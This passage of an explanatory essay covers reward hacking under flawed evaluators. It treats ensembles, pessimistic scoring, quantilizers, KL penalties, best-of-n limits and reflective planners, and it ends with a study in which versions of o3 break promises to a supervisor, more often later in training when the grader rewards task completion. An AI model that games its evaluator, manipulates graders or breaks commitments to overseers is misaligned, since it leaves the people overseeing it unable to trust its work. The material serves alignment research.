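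Averaging an ensemble's scores does not remove the errors its evaluators share. If every evaluator's error has a variance of 1 and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of k evaluators has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.5, averaging five evaluators reduces the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about disagreement, which measures the errors specific to each evaluator but not the error they all share. Evaluators trained on the same flawed comparisons may agree closely on T while all being wrong about V.

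Averaging still helps with the rest of the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which reward hacking falls as the ensemble grows. But even using evaluators from different developers may not be enough to prevent it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems by maximizing the average approval of four models, including itself. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the ensemble's approval kept rising.

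### How pessimistic to be

The three rules for combining scores are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from an imaginary opponent who can shift weight towards the ensemble's lowest scores, but pays a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence from the original weights. The resulting score is

−β · ln E[e^(−r/β)],

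where r is the score from a randomly chosen member. When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the average. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

If eight of ten evaluators score an answer 10 and the other two score it 0, the average is 8 and the variance is 16.

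| β | Exact formula | Average − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.20 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −8.00 |

The two rules agree when β is large. But when β is 0.5, the variance rule gives −8, although no evaluator scored the answer below 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, where finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. Even the variance is uncertain, since an estimate from five members has a typical relative error of about 71%. No choice of β helps if the spread of scores doesn't reflect the evaluators' real errors.

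Taking the lowest score can also leave a planner with no basis for choosing between answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case with two answers, neither of which is acceptable under every reward function that fits the data. The lowest score is 0 for both, so a pessimistic planner can't tell which one is good. The paper also gives a case in which pessimism finds a good answer, because one candidate is acceptable under every reward function that fits the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the worst case over an ensemble when training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

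### An agent that asks for help

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the problem of never acting by giving the agent a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. The agent has a set of world-models, each predicting what it will observe and how much reward it will get. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

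The agent defers to the mentor if every policy's worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do better by more than a random margin. To check the second condition, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount.

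Their main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened before and that the agent's class of models can represent, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know that it is possible.

The proof uses a hypothetical world that matches the real one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Before E, the two worlds produce the same evidence, so the agent can't rule out the hypothetical one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering that world, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

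If β is the share of belief that the agent's list has to cover and w is the initial probability of the imagined world, the agent avoids causing E throughout its life with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

This can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, a list that covers 95% of the agent's belief gives no guarantee. For a 99% guarantee, the list can leave out at most one part in a hundred million of that belief. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could help by raising the probability of the true world.

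The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the same caution would keep the agent from being the first to cure a disease. It also doesn't protect against an event that has already happened once, or against one that the mentor causes. The agent is impractical to compute except with very simple models, and Cohen and Hutter hope, but have not shown, that workable approximations would keep its guarantees.

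## Searching less hard

Pessimistic rules and ensembles change the scores. A planner can also keep a flawed evaluator and rely on it less by choosing a plan that scores well instead of the highest-scoring one.

### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficing planner accepts any plan whose score reaches a threshold. In the original delivery example, the tunnel, which scored 12, and the ring road, which scored 9, both meet a threshold of 8 minutes. If the software picks one at random, the van saves 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 7 for the highest-scored route.

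The rule still favours overrated plans, because a positive error helps a plan reach the threshold. Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Plans that score at least 3 have an average score of 3.51, and half of that is error. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the average error from 1.75 to 0.92, but it cuts the average true value by the same amount.

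Satisficing can also do worse than choosing at random. If the van doesn't fit in the tunnel, that route adds 6 minutes. The two routes that meet the threshold then save an average of 2 minutes, compared with 2.75 for a random choice among all four.

A threshold leaves open which of the passing plans the planner carries out. If the planner draws plans at random until one passes, it is the filter from the tail theorem, so with heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually becomes useless. But the highest-scored plan also passes, so an argmax planner counts as a satisficer whenever any plan reaches the threshold. MIRI describes a related objection, that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer because maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

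### Drawing from the top fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the plans a person could carry out, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring plan the person might choose.

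The reason to use a quantilizer is a limit on harm. Let D(p) be the probability of plan p under the base distribution, Q(p) its probability under the quantilizer, and H(p) ≥ 0 the harm it does. The quantilizer discards the plans below the top fraction and scales up the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so Q(p) is never more than D(p)/q. Therefore

Σ Q(p)H(p) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(p)H(p).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The score doesn't appear in the inequality, so the bound holds no matter how wrong the evaluator is.

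Suppose that one in a million of the plans people might try would cause a $10 billion accident. A plan drawn at random from these has an expected harm of $10,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing the accident, so its expected harm is at most $1 million. If the disastrous plans have the highest scores, an argmax planner causes the accident every time, and so does a quantilizer with q set to one in a million.

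The same limit addresses the objection about building a maximizer. If people would almost never hand their decision to a maximizer, a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely do so either.

Among rules that never make a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the top plans as much probability as the limit allows. Any other rule that makes some plan 1/q times as likely has the same worst case, in which all the harm comes from that plan. So if the designers know only the average harm under the base distribution, they can't guarantee lower expected harm without accepting a lower expected score.

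*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when such a guarantee extends to true value. If the evaluator never underrates a plan and overrates plans from the base distribution by k on average, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. If the evaluator can also underrate plans by up to c, the guarantee worsens by (1 − q)c/q, which is 99c when q is 1%. This is because underrated plans can offset severely overrated ones in the average, so k can be small even when some plans are severely overrated. If errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

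Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, using human play as the base distribution and a deliberately flawed score. In one game, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel far. In all three games, agents trained to maximize the flawed score got little true reward, and the quantilizers beat them. But only the hopping quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a useful guarantee. The proofs assume a quantilizer that draws exactly from the right distribution, but these quantilizers were neural networks trained on recorded games. A small q leaves them little to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

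### Hard tasks and long tasks

Turner objects that for a hard task there may be no base distribution and threshold that make a quantilizer both safe and useful. If a random plan from the base distribution succeeds with probability s, the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q, so it needs a q close to s to succeed reliably. If only one in a billion human plans would work, a quantilizer with such a q could cause up to a billion times the base distribution's expected harm.

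How well a quantilizer does depends on how common good and deceptive plans are. Suppose a fraction g of plans are good, a fraction d are deceptive, and the deceptive ones score highest. The best choice is q = g + d, which gives a good plan with probability g/(g + d). If one plan in a billion is good and one in a trillion is deceptive, the quantilizer picks a good plan 99.9% of the time. If one in a million is deceptive instead, even the best q gives a good plan only 0.1% of the time.

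The designers could make good plans more common by replacing ordinary people's plans in the base distribution with those of experts, or of an AI system trained to imitate experts. But if they train the base distribution on the flawed score, deceptive plans may become more common too, and the quantilizer's guarantee does not cover that earlier selection.

In long tasks, quantilizing at every step weakens the limit on harm, because the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 10%, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the rule once to whole policies avoids this, but then a 10% quantilizer may hardly change any single action. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

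### Best-of-n with a fixed n

The expected harm from best-of-n is at most n times that of a single draw from the base distribution, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. This is because the winning plan can't do more harm than the total that all n candidates would do, and each candidate is a single draw from the base distribution.

KL divergence gives another way to compare the two rules. For a new distribution P and a base distribution D, it is the average of ln(P/D) over draws from P. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every plan it keeps by 1/q, so its divergence is ln(1/q). For best-of-n, the winner's rank r has the density n·r^(n−1) given earlier, compared with 1 for a random draw. Since ln r averages −1/n under this density, the divergence is

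ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if two draws never have the same score. If ties are possible, for example because the same plan can come up twice, it gives only an upper limit. The table compares the two rules when scores follow a standard normal distribution.

| Limit on harm, as a multiple of the base distribution's | Average score, quantilizer | Average score, best-of-n | KL divergence, quantilizer | KL divergence, best-of-n |
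|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.95 | 4.86 | 13.82 | 12.82 |

Each further increase in the score allows a larger increase in possible harm. Raising the limit from 100 to a million less than doubles the average score but allows 10,000 times as much harm.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a low risk of harm. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 and raises the chance of a one-in-a-million accident to at most one in 10,000. But another policy with the same divergence could cause that accident about 30% of the time, by making it far more likely and changing little else.

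### Penalties on KL divergence

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They then train the model to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the original, so a larger β keeps it closer to the original.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. If scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target score and any divergence limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit.

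To construct such a policy, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Those outcomes score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average score. If the original probability was F, the divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln(c/(tF)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, −ln F grows more slowly than t, so this quantity shrinks to zero as t increases. Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and c is 100. Each policy in the table then raises the average score by about 150.

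| Threshold (t) | Original probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 million | 10^−18 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0031 |
| 100 million | 10^−24 | 1 in a million | 0.00004 |

In the last row, the policy behaves exactly like the original except in about one run in a million, when it produces something with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change the average true value, so the extra score is almost all error. This argument doesn't require errors to be independent of true value.

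A quantilizer can't choose these policies. Even the one in the top row makes some outcomes 10 billion times as likely, while a quantilizer with q = 1% can't make any outcome more than 100 times as likely. Limiting the range of possible scores also blocks the construction, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers cap its reward for profit or loss. Once a loss reached the cap, the agent would have no incentive to prevent a larger one.

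The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow during training, which might still raise true value. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

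To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

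Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would give a divergence of about 13, yet it would raise the average score by less than 0.03. In the construction, by contrast, a small divergence produces an enormous gain.

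These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed. However, the researchers could measure only scores, and they searched a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues saw came from errors that depend on true value. In that case, neither light tails nor a KL penalty guarantees a good result.

### How much to select

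Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on the regret of best-of-n from two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the scores over the base policy's answers. The other is C, the coverage, which measures how much more often an ideal policy gives its answers than the base policy does. When values lie between 0 and 1, the limit is roughly

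C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and a logarithm. More draws reduce C/n because they make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates. The other term comes from the same step as the quantilizer's guarantee. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the winner's mean squared error is at most nε² and its average error at most ε√n.

If C is 16 and ε is 0.002, the formula gives 0.18 for n = 100, 0.08 for n = 400 and 0.40 for n = 40,000. These are upper bounds on regret, and best-of-n often does much better. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret grows in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

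They propose a rule that separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. It gives an answer with score U a weight of (U − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, and sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then draws an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. Then λ is 0.8, so the rule draws only from the top fifth of answers and makes none of them more than 10 times as likely as it was before weighting. Sampling more answers makes the draw more accurate without making the selection stricter, so the rule's limit on regret stays the same as the number of candidates grows. With the right β, that limit is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

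In one test, a small language model answered school mathematics problems and a weak reward model chose among 8,192 answers to each. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the language model's ordinary answers, while the new rule left it about the same. With a better reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the researchers used the best β for each comparison.

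*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, which uses a sample of answers with both scores and true values to calculate the n at which the average true value stops rising. HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule, which draws one of n answers with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the answer's score. Setting λ = 0 ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives best-of-n. In an experiment where higher scores went with lower true value among the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

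The method relies on their theorem that true value has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever the relationship between score and value, but this doesn't hold for every relationship. Suppose answers in the bottom 90% by score are worthless and the others are worth 1, except that answers in the top 0.01% are also worthless unless they are in the top one in 100 million. The expected true value is then 0.10 with one draw, 0.99 with a hundred, 0.01 with a million and almost 1 with ten billion. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, that the expected true value of best-of-n has no more turning points than the curve of average true value against score rank. Stopping at the first decline is therefore the best policy only if that curve has a single peak.

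Gui and colleagues propose capping n only where the top-scored answers are found to be worse than average. They check for this on half of the questions and test the cap on the other half. The check reliably predicted where a cap would help, although the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers predicted this about equally well.

Both methods need true values for a sample of answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a rule that needs only the scores. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to them, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and estimates the n at which wrong answers start to outscore correct ones. But if the evaluator gives wrong answers higher scores on average, the rule swaps the two groups. The distributions might also separate long answers from short ones instead of right from wrong.

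### Competing with planners that search more

A planner that limits its search might lose to a rival that doesn't. If scores are accurate, the rival finds better plans, and how much better depends on how true values are distributed. With standard normal values, the top 1% of plans average 2.67 and the top one in a million average 4.95, so selecting 10,000 times as hard less than doubles the average. But if the chance that a plan is worth more than v is 1/v², the averages are 20 and 2,000. In that case, a planner that stops at the top 1% gives up 99% of the value its rival gets.

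When the evaluator is flawed, a rival that searches harder has an advantage only until the true value of the chosen plans peaks. Carey's maximizing agents searched hardest but did worse than agents that only imitated people. A company that searches past the peak pays for extra computing power and gets worse plans, so it has a selfish reason to stop.

That reason no longer holds if customers judge by the score. A company that reports the highest benchmark result may win business even if its product is worse, and a more careful competitor can't easily prove that its own is better. The company may also keep the profits from good plans while other people suffer the harm from bad ones. It could then gain from searching well beyond the point that is best for everyone. A competitor's decision to use a larger q wouldn't protect anyone from that harm, so limits on search would have to apply to both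 companies.

Sometimes a company can compete by improving its candidates instead. In Stroebl and colleagues' programming tests, one attempt by a strong model beat unlimited attempts by several weaker models.

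## Planners that choose how to search

Quantilizers and caps on n limit a search by a rule that the designers set in advance. Turner argues that a capable planner would limit its own search. It could predict that if it scored every possible plan and carried out the one with the highest score, it would end up with a plan that it had overrated, so it would search in some other way. A reflective planner is one that predicts the results of its own ways of searching and chooses among them.

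People routinely predict the result of a search before deciding whether to run it. A writer does this when considering whether five more minutes of thought would improve a paragraph. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* applies the idea to an AI that wants to make diamonds. The AI could look for ideas by simulating hostile superintelligences, or it could look for improvements to its manufacturing process. It predicts that the simulations would trick it and lead to few diamonds, so it works on the manufacturing process.

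This works as long as the AI can predict which searches tend to find deceptive plans, even if it can't recognize such a plan when it sees one. Like value-child in the earlier thought experiment, the AI could still be fooled by a deceptive plan it finds by accident, but it has no reason to look for one.

Arbital posed the simplified problem of designing a diamond maximizer that has unlimited computing power and never reasons about itself. Turner suspects that this simplification makes the problem impossible, because it removes the planner's best protection.

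### Values that steer the search

Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions, called a shard, rather than a quantity to maximize. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as one that makes candy the next goal when the person is hungry and near some. Someone who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would have lost one of these rules but would still like candy. However, a search for whatever activates the rules most strongly might find something that isn't candy.

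Values can also influence which situations a person gets into. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this before he goes, he will avoid the house because he is kind. Similarly, a planner could, because of its values, avoid searches that would lead it to act against them.

### The planner step by step

Turner's program for an agent that values diamonds, mentioned earlier, is a sketch of such a planner in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It works as follows:

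1. Start with a plan to do nothing, predict its consequences and count the diamonds.
2. Ask a generative model, which proposes ideas, for five changes to the plan.
3. Take the changes one at a time and predict the consequences of each changed plan.
4. Adopt the first change that leads to more predicted diamonds, then ask for five more.
5. When no proposed change helps, carry out the plan.

Step 3 of the published code predicts the consequences of the old plan, so the code would never adopt a change, but Turner's notes in the code make the intention clear.

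Suppose doing nothing yields no diamonds and the first proposal, to look for diamonds nearby, would yield three. The planner adopts that proposal without examining the other four, even if one of them would yield fifty.

The planner is reflective because its plans can also include running a different search. A later proposal might be to study ways of synthesizing diamonds, with a predicted yield of 10,000 diamonds. Another might be to score every possible plan and carry out the winner. If the planner predicts that the winner would be a trick that yields no diamonds, it rejects this proposal, as it would any other change that doesn't add diamonds.

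Accepting the first improvement does not by itself protect a planner from evaluation errors. If every proposal were an independent random draw, the planner would end up with the highest-scored plan it had examined, as in best-of-n. Turner compares the planner to gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which reduces a network's error step by step without finding the network with the smallest possible error. Such a planner differs from exhaustive search, but many small steps can still lead to a badly overrated plan.

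### Where the safety would come from

The planner could avoid deceptive plans without reflection, either because it considers few candidates or because its generative model rarely produces deceptive ones. It could also avoid them by rejecting searches that would find them, which requires reflection.

Suppose one proposal in a million is deceptive. A planner that considers a hundred proposals has a 0.01% chance of encountering a deceptive one, but a planner that considers a million has a 63% chance. A better generative model might reduce the rate to one in a trillion, and the planner could then consider a billion proposals with a 0.1% chance of encountering a deceptive one. In each case, an unreflective planner that used the same model and considered the same number of proposals would be just as safe.

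A commenter on Turner's post listed similar features, including searching near a familiar starting point and using learned rules of thumb to generate plans. The commenter argued that designers can combine these features in any proportion, and that dividing agents into those that optimize evaluations and those that act on values makes it harder to see which feature matters. Turner agreed that researchers should pay more attention to mechanisms, but still thought the division was natural. Turner also doubted that staying close to familiar plans was the right description, because an agent with values might consider very strange and impressive plans.

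If so, the planner can't rely on a small or conventional search, and more depends on how well it judges its own search methods.

### Does this only move the error up a level?

We can test this with the earlier example, in which 1% of candidates were bad plans worth −10 each, with very noisy scores, and the evaluator scored the rest perfectly. Suppose a reflective planner can choose how many plans to search before it carries out the highest-scored one. The last column gives its forecasts if it believes bad plans are a hundred times rarer than they are.

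| Plans searched | Average true value | Forecast with the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 1.63 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | −4.76 | 3.12 |
| 10,000 | −10.00 | 2.75 |

A planner that treats its scores as accurate chooses the largest search, expecting a value of about 15 and getting −10. If it knows how common the bad plans are and how noisy their scores are, it searches 30 plans and gets 1.63, even though it can't tell which plans are bad. Searching 10 or 100 plans works nearly as well, so a small mistake does little harm. But a planner with the wrong belief in the last column searches a thousand plans, expecting 3.12 and getting −4.76.

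Reflection therefore does move the error up a level, from plans to searches, but the planner has far fewer searches to compare. If six searches are equally good and the planner's forecasts for them have independent normal errors, the highest forecast is too high by 1.27 standard deviations on average. With 10,000 equally good plans, the figure is 3.85. The forecasts for searches might have larger errors than the scores for plans, though, especially for searches unlike any the planner has tried.

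This advantage also depends on keeping the list of search methods short. A search method is a program, and there are as many possible programs as there are plans. A planner that scored every possible search method and ran the highest-scored one would again be selecting for evaluation errors.

One reader of Turner's post suggested how to avoid an endless series of levels. A planner may sometimes compare several combinations of a search method and an evaluator, but normally it produces one out of habit, without scoring the alternatives. The top level then has no score to exploit, so the planner's safety depends on whether it learned good habits.

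### Rating a search with the evaluator it would fool

The alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar proposed a more formal version. The agent is loyal to an ideal standard, U_ideal, which is its own version of true value. It uses an evaluator, Eval, to estimate how good plans are by that standard. It also uses Eval to judge the plan of scoring many plans with Eval and carrying out the winner. If Eval accounts for its own flaws, this plan gets a low score, so the agent doesn't carry it out.

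Suppose Eval rates the agent's best ordinary plan at 8 and estimates that one possible plan in a billion is worthless but would score 10 million. A search of a trillion plans would include about a thousand of these and choose one of them, so Eval rates the search at about 0 and the agent keeps its ordinary plan.

If the agent ran the search anyway, Eval would rate the winning plan at 10 million and the agent would carry it out. Eval rates the same action very differently depending on whether its input includes the details of the winning plan. The agent is safe only if it decides whether to run the search before it sees the plan the search would find.

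In Hebbar's framework, an agent would replace its evaluator, Eval, with a new one, Eval2, if Eval predicted that Eval2 would estimate U_ideal more accurately. That prediction can be wrong too, so an agent that compared a huge number of possible replacements could pick one that Eval seriously overrates.

Hebbar was replying to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment. Dai had described two ways for people to get the benefits of considering more plans without too much risk. They can choose how many plans to consider and where to look, or they can improve their judgement until a wider search becomes safe. Hebbar asked what the judgement should improve towards, and suggested U_ideal.

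Dai found this tempting but had no description of an ideal standard that would be safe to maximize, and asked what approximating one would mean. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. But Dai had learned of that idea from a blog, and asked what Dai's judgement could have been approximating before then. A person can also decide later that the ideal was a bad one.

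In Dai's own account, people judge plans without an ideal standard, using a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and remembered conclusions. They have regretted past choices and seen propaganda persuade others, so they know that some plans can fool them. They can improve their judgment by looking for patterns in their mistakes, working through moral dilemmas and talking to people they trust.

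Another commenter suggested that people try to predict their own later judgement. Someone who expects to like coffee and then finds it disgusting has made an error by this standard. But the standard would miss plans that change the later judgement, such as joining a cult that leaves its members delighted with their choice.

Turner replied to Hebbar that people have no ideal standard beyond their ordinary values. The same values that make someone look for food also guide their thoughts about how to think. This answer works well enough for an AI that wants diamonds, which can call a plan a mistake if the plan would produce fewer diamonds than predicted. Dai's question is harder to answer for goals that nobody can define, such as a good life, because it isn't clear what would count as a mistake.

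### Whether other planners could use the same protection

Shah doubts that these safeguards favour an agent with its own values over one that wants high evaluations. The second agent's evaluator could use them too, for example by examining how the agent found a plan. In Turner's code, only the scoring function would have to change.

Turner again replied that the two agents would also propose different plans. An animal welfare campaigner and a business owner think of different plans because they have spent years learning about different things.

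Shah also questioned whether an agent that wants high evaluations is working against itself. AIXI, for example, maximizes its reward and has no other standard for judging that reward mistaken. A commenter had argued that any such agent would want to abandon this way of thinking, but conceded the point. Even Bill, who wants only to believe he has diamonds, could plan carefully. Before putting electrodes in his brain, he might study consciousness to make sure he would still be the person enjoying the belief.

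One possible advantage of an agent guided by evaluations is that its designers don't need to decide in advance what they want. If they are unsure whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the evaluator can give the highest score to a plan that helps them find out. The commenter replied that such an agent would still want to manipulate the evaluator, and that people would have to keep restraining it for as long as it ran, whereas an agent with the right values would help to keep its own thinking on track. By the end of the exchange, both agreed it wasn't obvious which design was better, though the commenter still leaned towards the agent with values.

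That advantage depends on giving the agent the right values, which Shah thinks requires reliable feedback during training. Shah also points out that good values don't make an agent careful. If people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves by accident.

### Who decides what counts as an error

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a reflective AI would avoid what it considers mistakes, and its standard may differ from its designer's. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and trains an AI whose idea of a diamond is slightly different. If the AI finds an easy way to make something that fits only its own idea, the designer would call this exploiting a loophole, but the AI would consider it an ingenious way to make lots of diamonds. Reflection would therefore give it no reason to stop.

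Byrnes concluded that the two kinds of agent have the same problem. The conflict is easy to see when an evaluator sits between the designer and the AI. When the AI has its own values, the conflict is between the AI and the designer, and it is easy to overlook if the description leaves out the designer. Byrnes also thought Turner's case was really against simple evaluators that never change. An evaluator that compared each plan with a billion remembered examples could lose a few of them without much harm, just as a person can lose one of the rules that make up a liking for candy.

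Turner later attributed much of the apparent disagreement with Byrnes to unclear writing. Replying to a similar objection, Turner said that a child who prefers mocha isn't looking for ways to upset a parent who prefers latte. An AI that wants paperclips would still be dangerous to people because it would take resources they need, not because it was searching for flaws in its own values.

This distinction affects the outcome less than Turner's reply suggests. The planner in the earlier happiness example gave up all beauty even though it placed no negative value on it. An AI with incomplete values could likewise give up whatever those values leave out, without wanting to deceive anyone.

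Another commenter worried that a slightly stronger desire for candy might suddenly make an AI willing to kill people for their candy. Turner agreed that small changes in an AI's values could cause abrupt changes in behaviour and called this a key source of danger, but expected many other changes to be harmless.

### From loose values to explicit goals

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis accepts that most people usually act on loose, situational values, but doubts that a very capable agent would keep doing so. Suppose value-child, the boy who cares about working hard, has to study remotely while staying with his grandmother on a tropical island. He learned his good habits at school, and they don't prepare him for the sound of the sea, a constant supply of cake, and lessons he can always watch tomorrow. He will adapt much faster if he realizes that he values hard work, makes it an explicit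 goal, and checks every new distraction against it.

In another example, a man who fears spiders agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. He doesn't picture the house in detail, so his fear doesn't affect his decision, and he wakes with a spider on his nose. If he had known that avoiding spiders was one of his goals, he would have asked whether an abandoned house was likely to contain any.

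Explicit goals are therefore useful, and Ruthenis expects an increasingly intelligent AI to work out what all its values are for and combine them into a single goal. It would then maximize that goal, so any mistake in combining the values could become disastrous. Ruthenis compares this to a kind person who adopts a simple moral theory and does terrible things in its name. The AI might conclude that its concern for people was a means to some more abstract purpose that doesn't require people.

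Another commenter defended Turner's view. Value-child adopts hard work as an explicit goal only because his existing values favour it, and those values still influence what he does with that goal. Few children who believe in not killing people give up that belief when they study philosophy. Someone who values time with their family wouldn't spend years turning that value into a formula before going home to see them.

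Ruthenis replied that turning values into a formula is hard for people but would be easy for a superintelligence. The commenter thought doing so would still be an unnecessary gamble, since an AI that needed help could run exact copies of itself.

An agent can also have an explicit goal without maximizing it over every possible plan. Value-child can check for distractions without looking for the life that contains the most work. Ruthenis gives a good reason to expect agents to have explicit goals, but a weaker reason to expect them to search without limit for ways to achieve those goals.

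### Becoming more intelligent

Turner raised a further objection in an imagined conversation with Nate Soares of MIRI. A more intelligent AI can consider more plans, so even if it starts with a safe way of searching, improving itself might bring the curse back.

Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that led it to deceive itself. If it predicted that an upgrade would do this, it would reject the upgrade because the result would be fewer diamonds. The imagined Soares objects that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner replies that this problem is easier than the one people face, because the AI has advantages they lack.

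But the AI has to make the prediction before the upgrade, about a mind more capable than its own. The planner that underestimated the number of bad plans was also aiming for a good result, but it chose the harmful search because its forecast was wrong. An AI could reduce this risk by making small changes and checking the effects, as long as the problem appears gradually. If the problem appears only in very large searches, like the earlier flaw that affects one plan in a million, a series of successful tests may give false reassurance.

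### Whether training produces agents that seek high grades

Turner proposes creating an AI that values diamonds by rewarding it in training for collecting them. The AI might learn to value either diamonds or whatever earns the reward. The two outcomes look the same as long as the grader rewards what the designers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the developer's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of instructions because a model might disbelieve an instruction or recognize it as a test.

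They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
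| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This difference is more informative than the individual rates because both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises than before, probably by drawing its attention to honesty.

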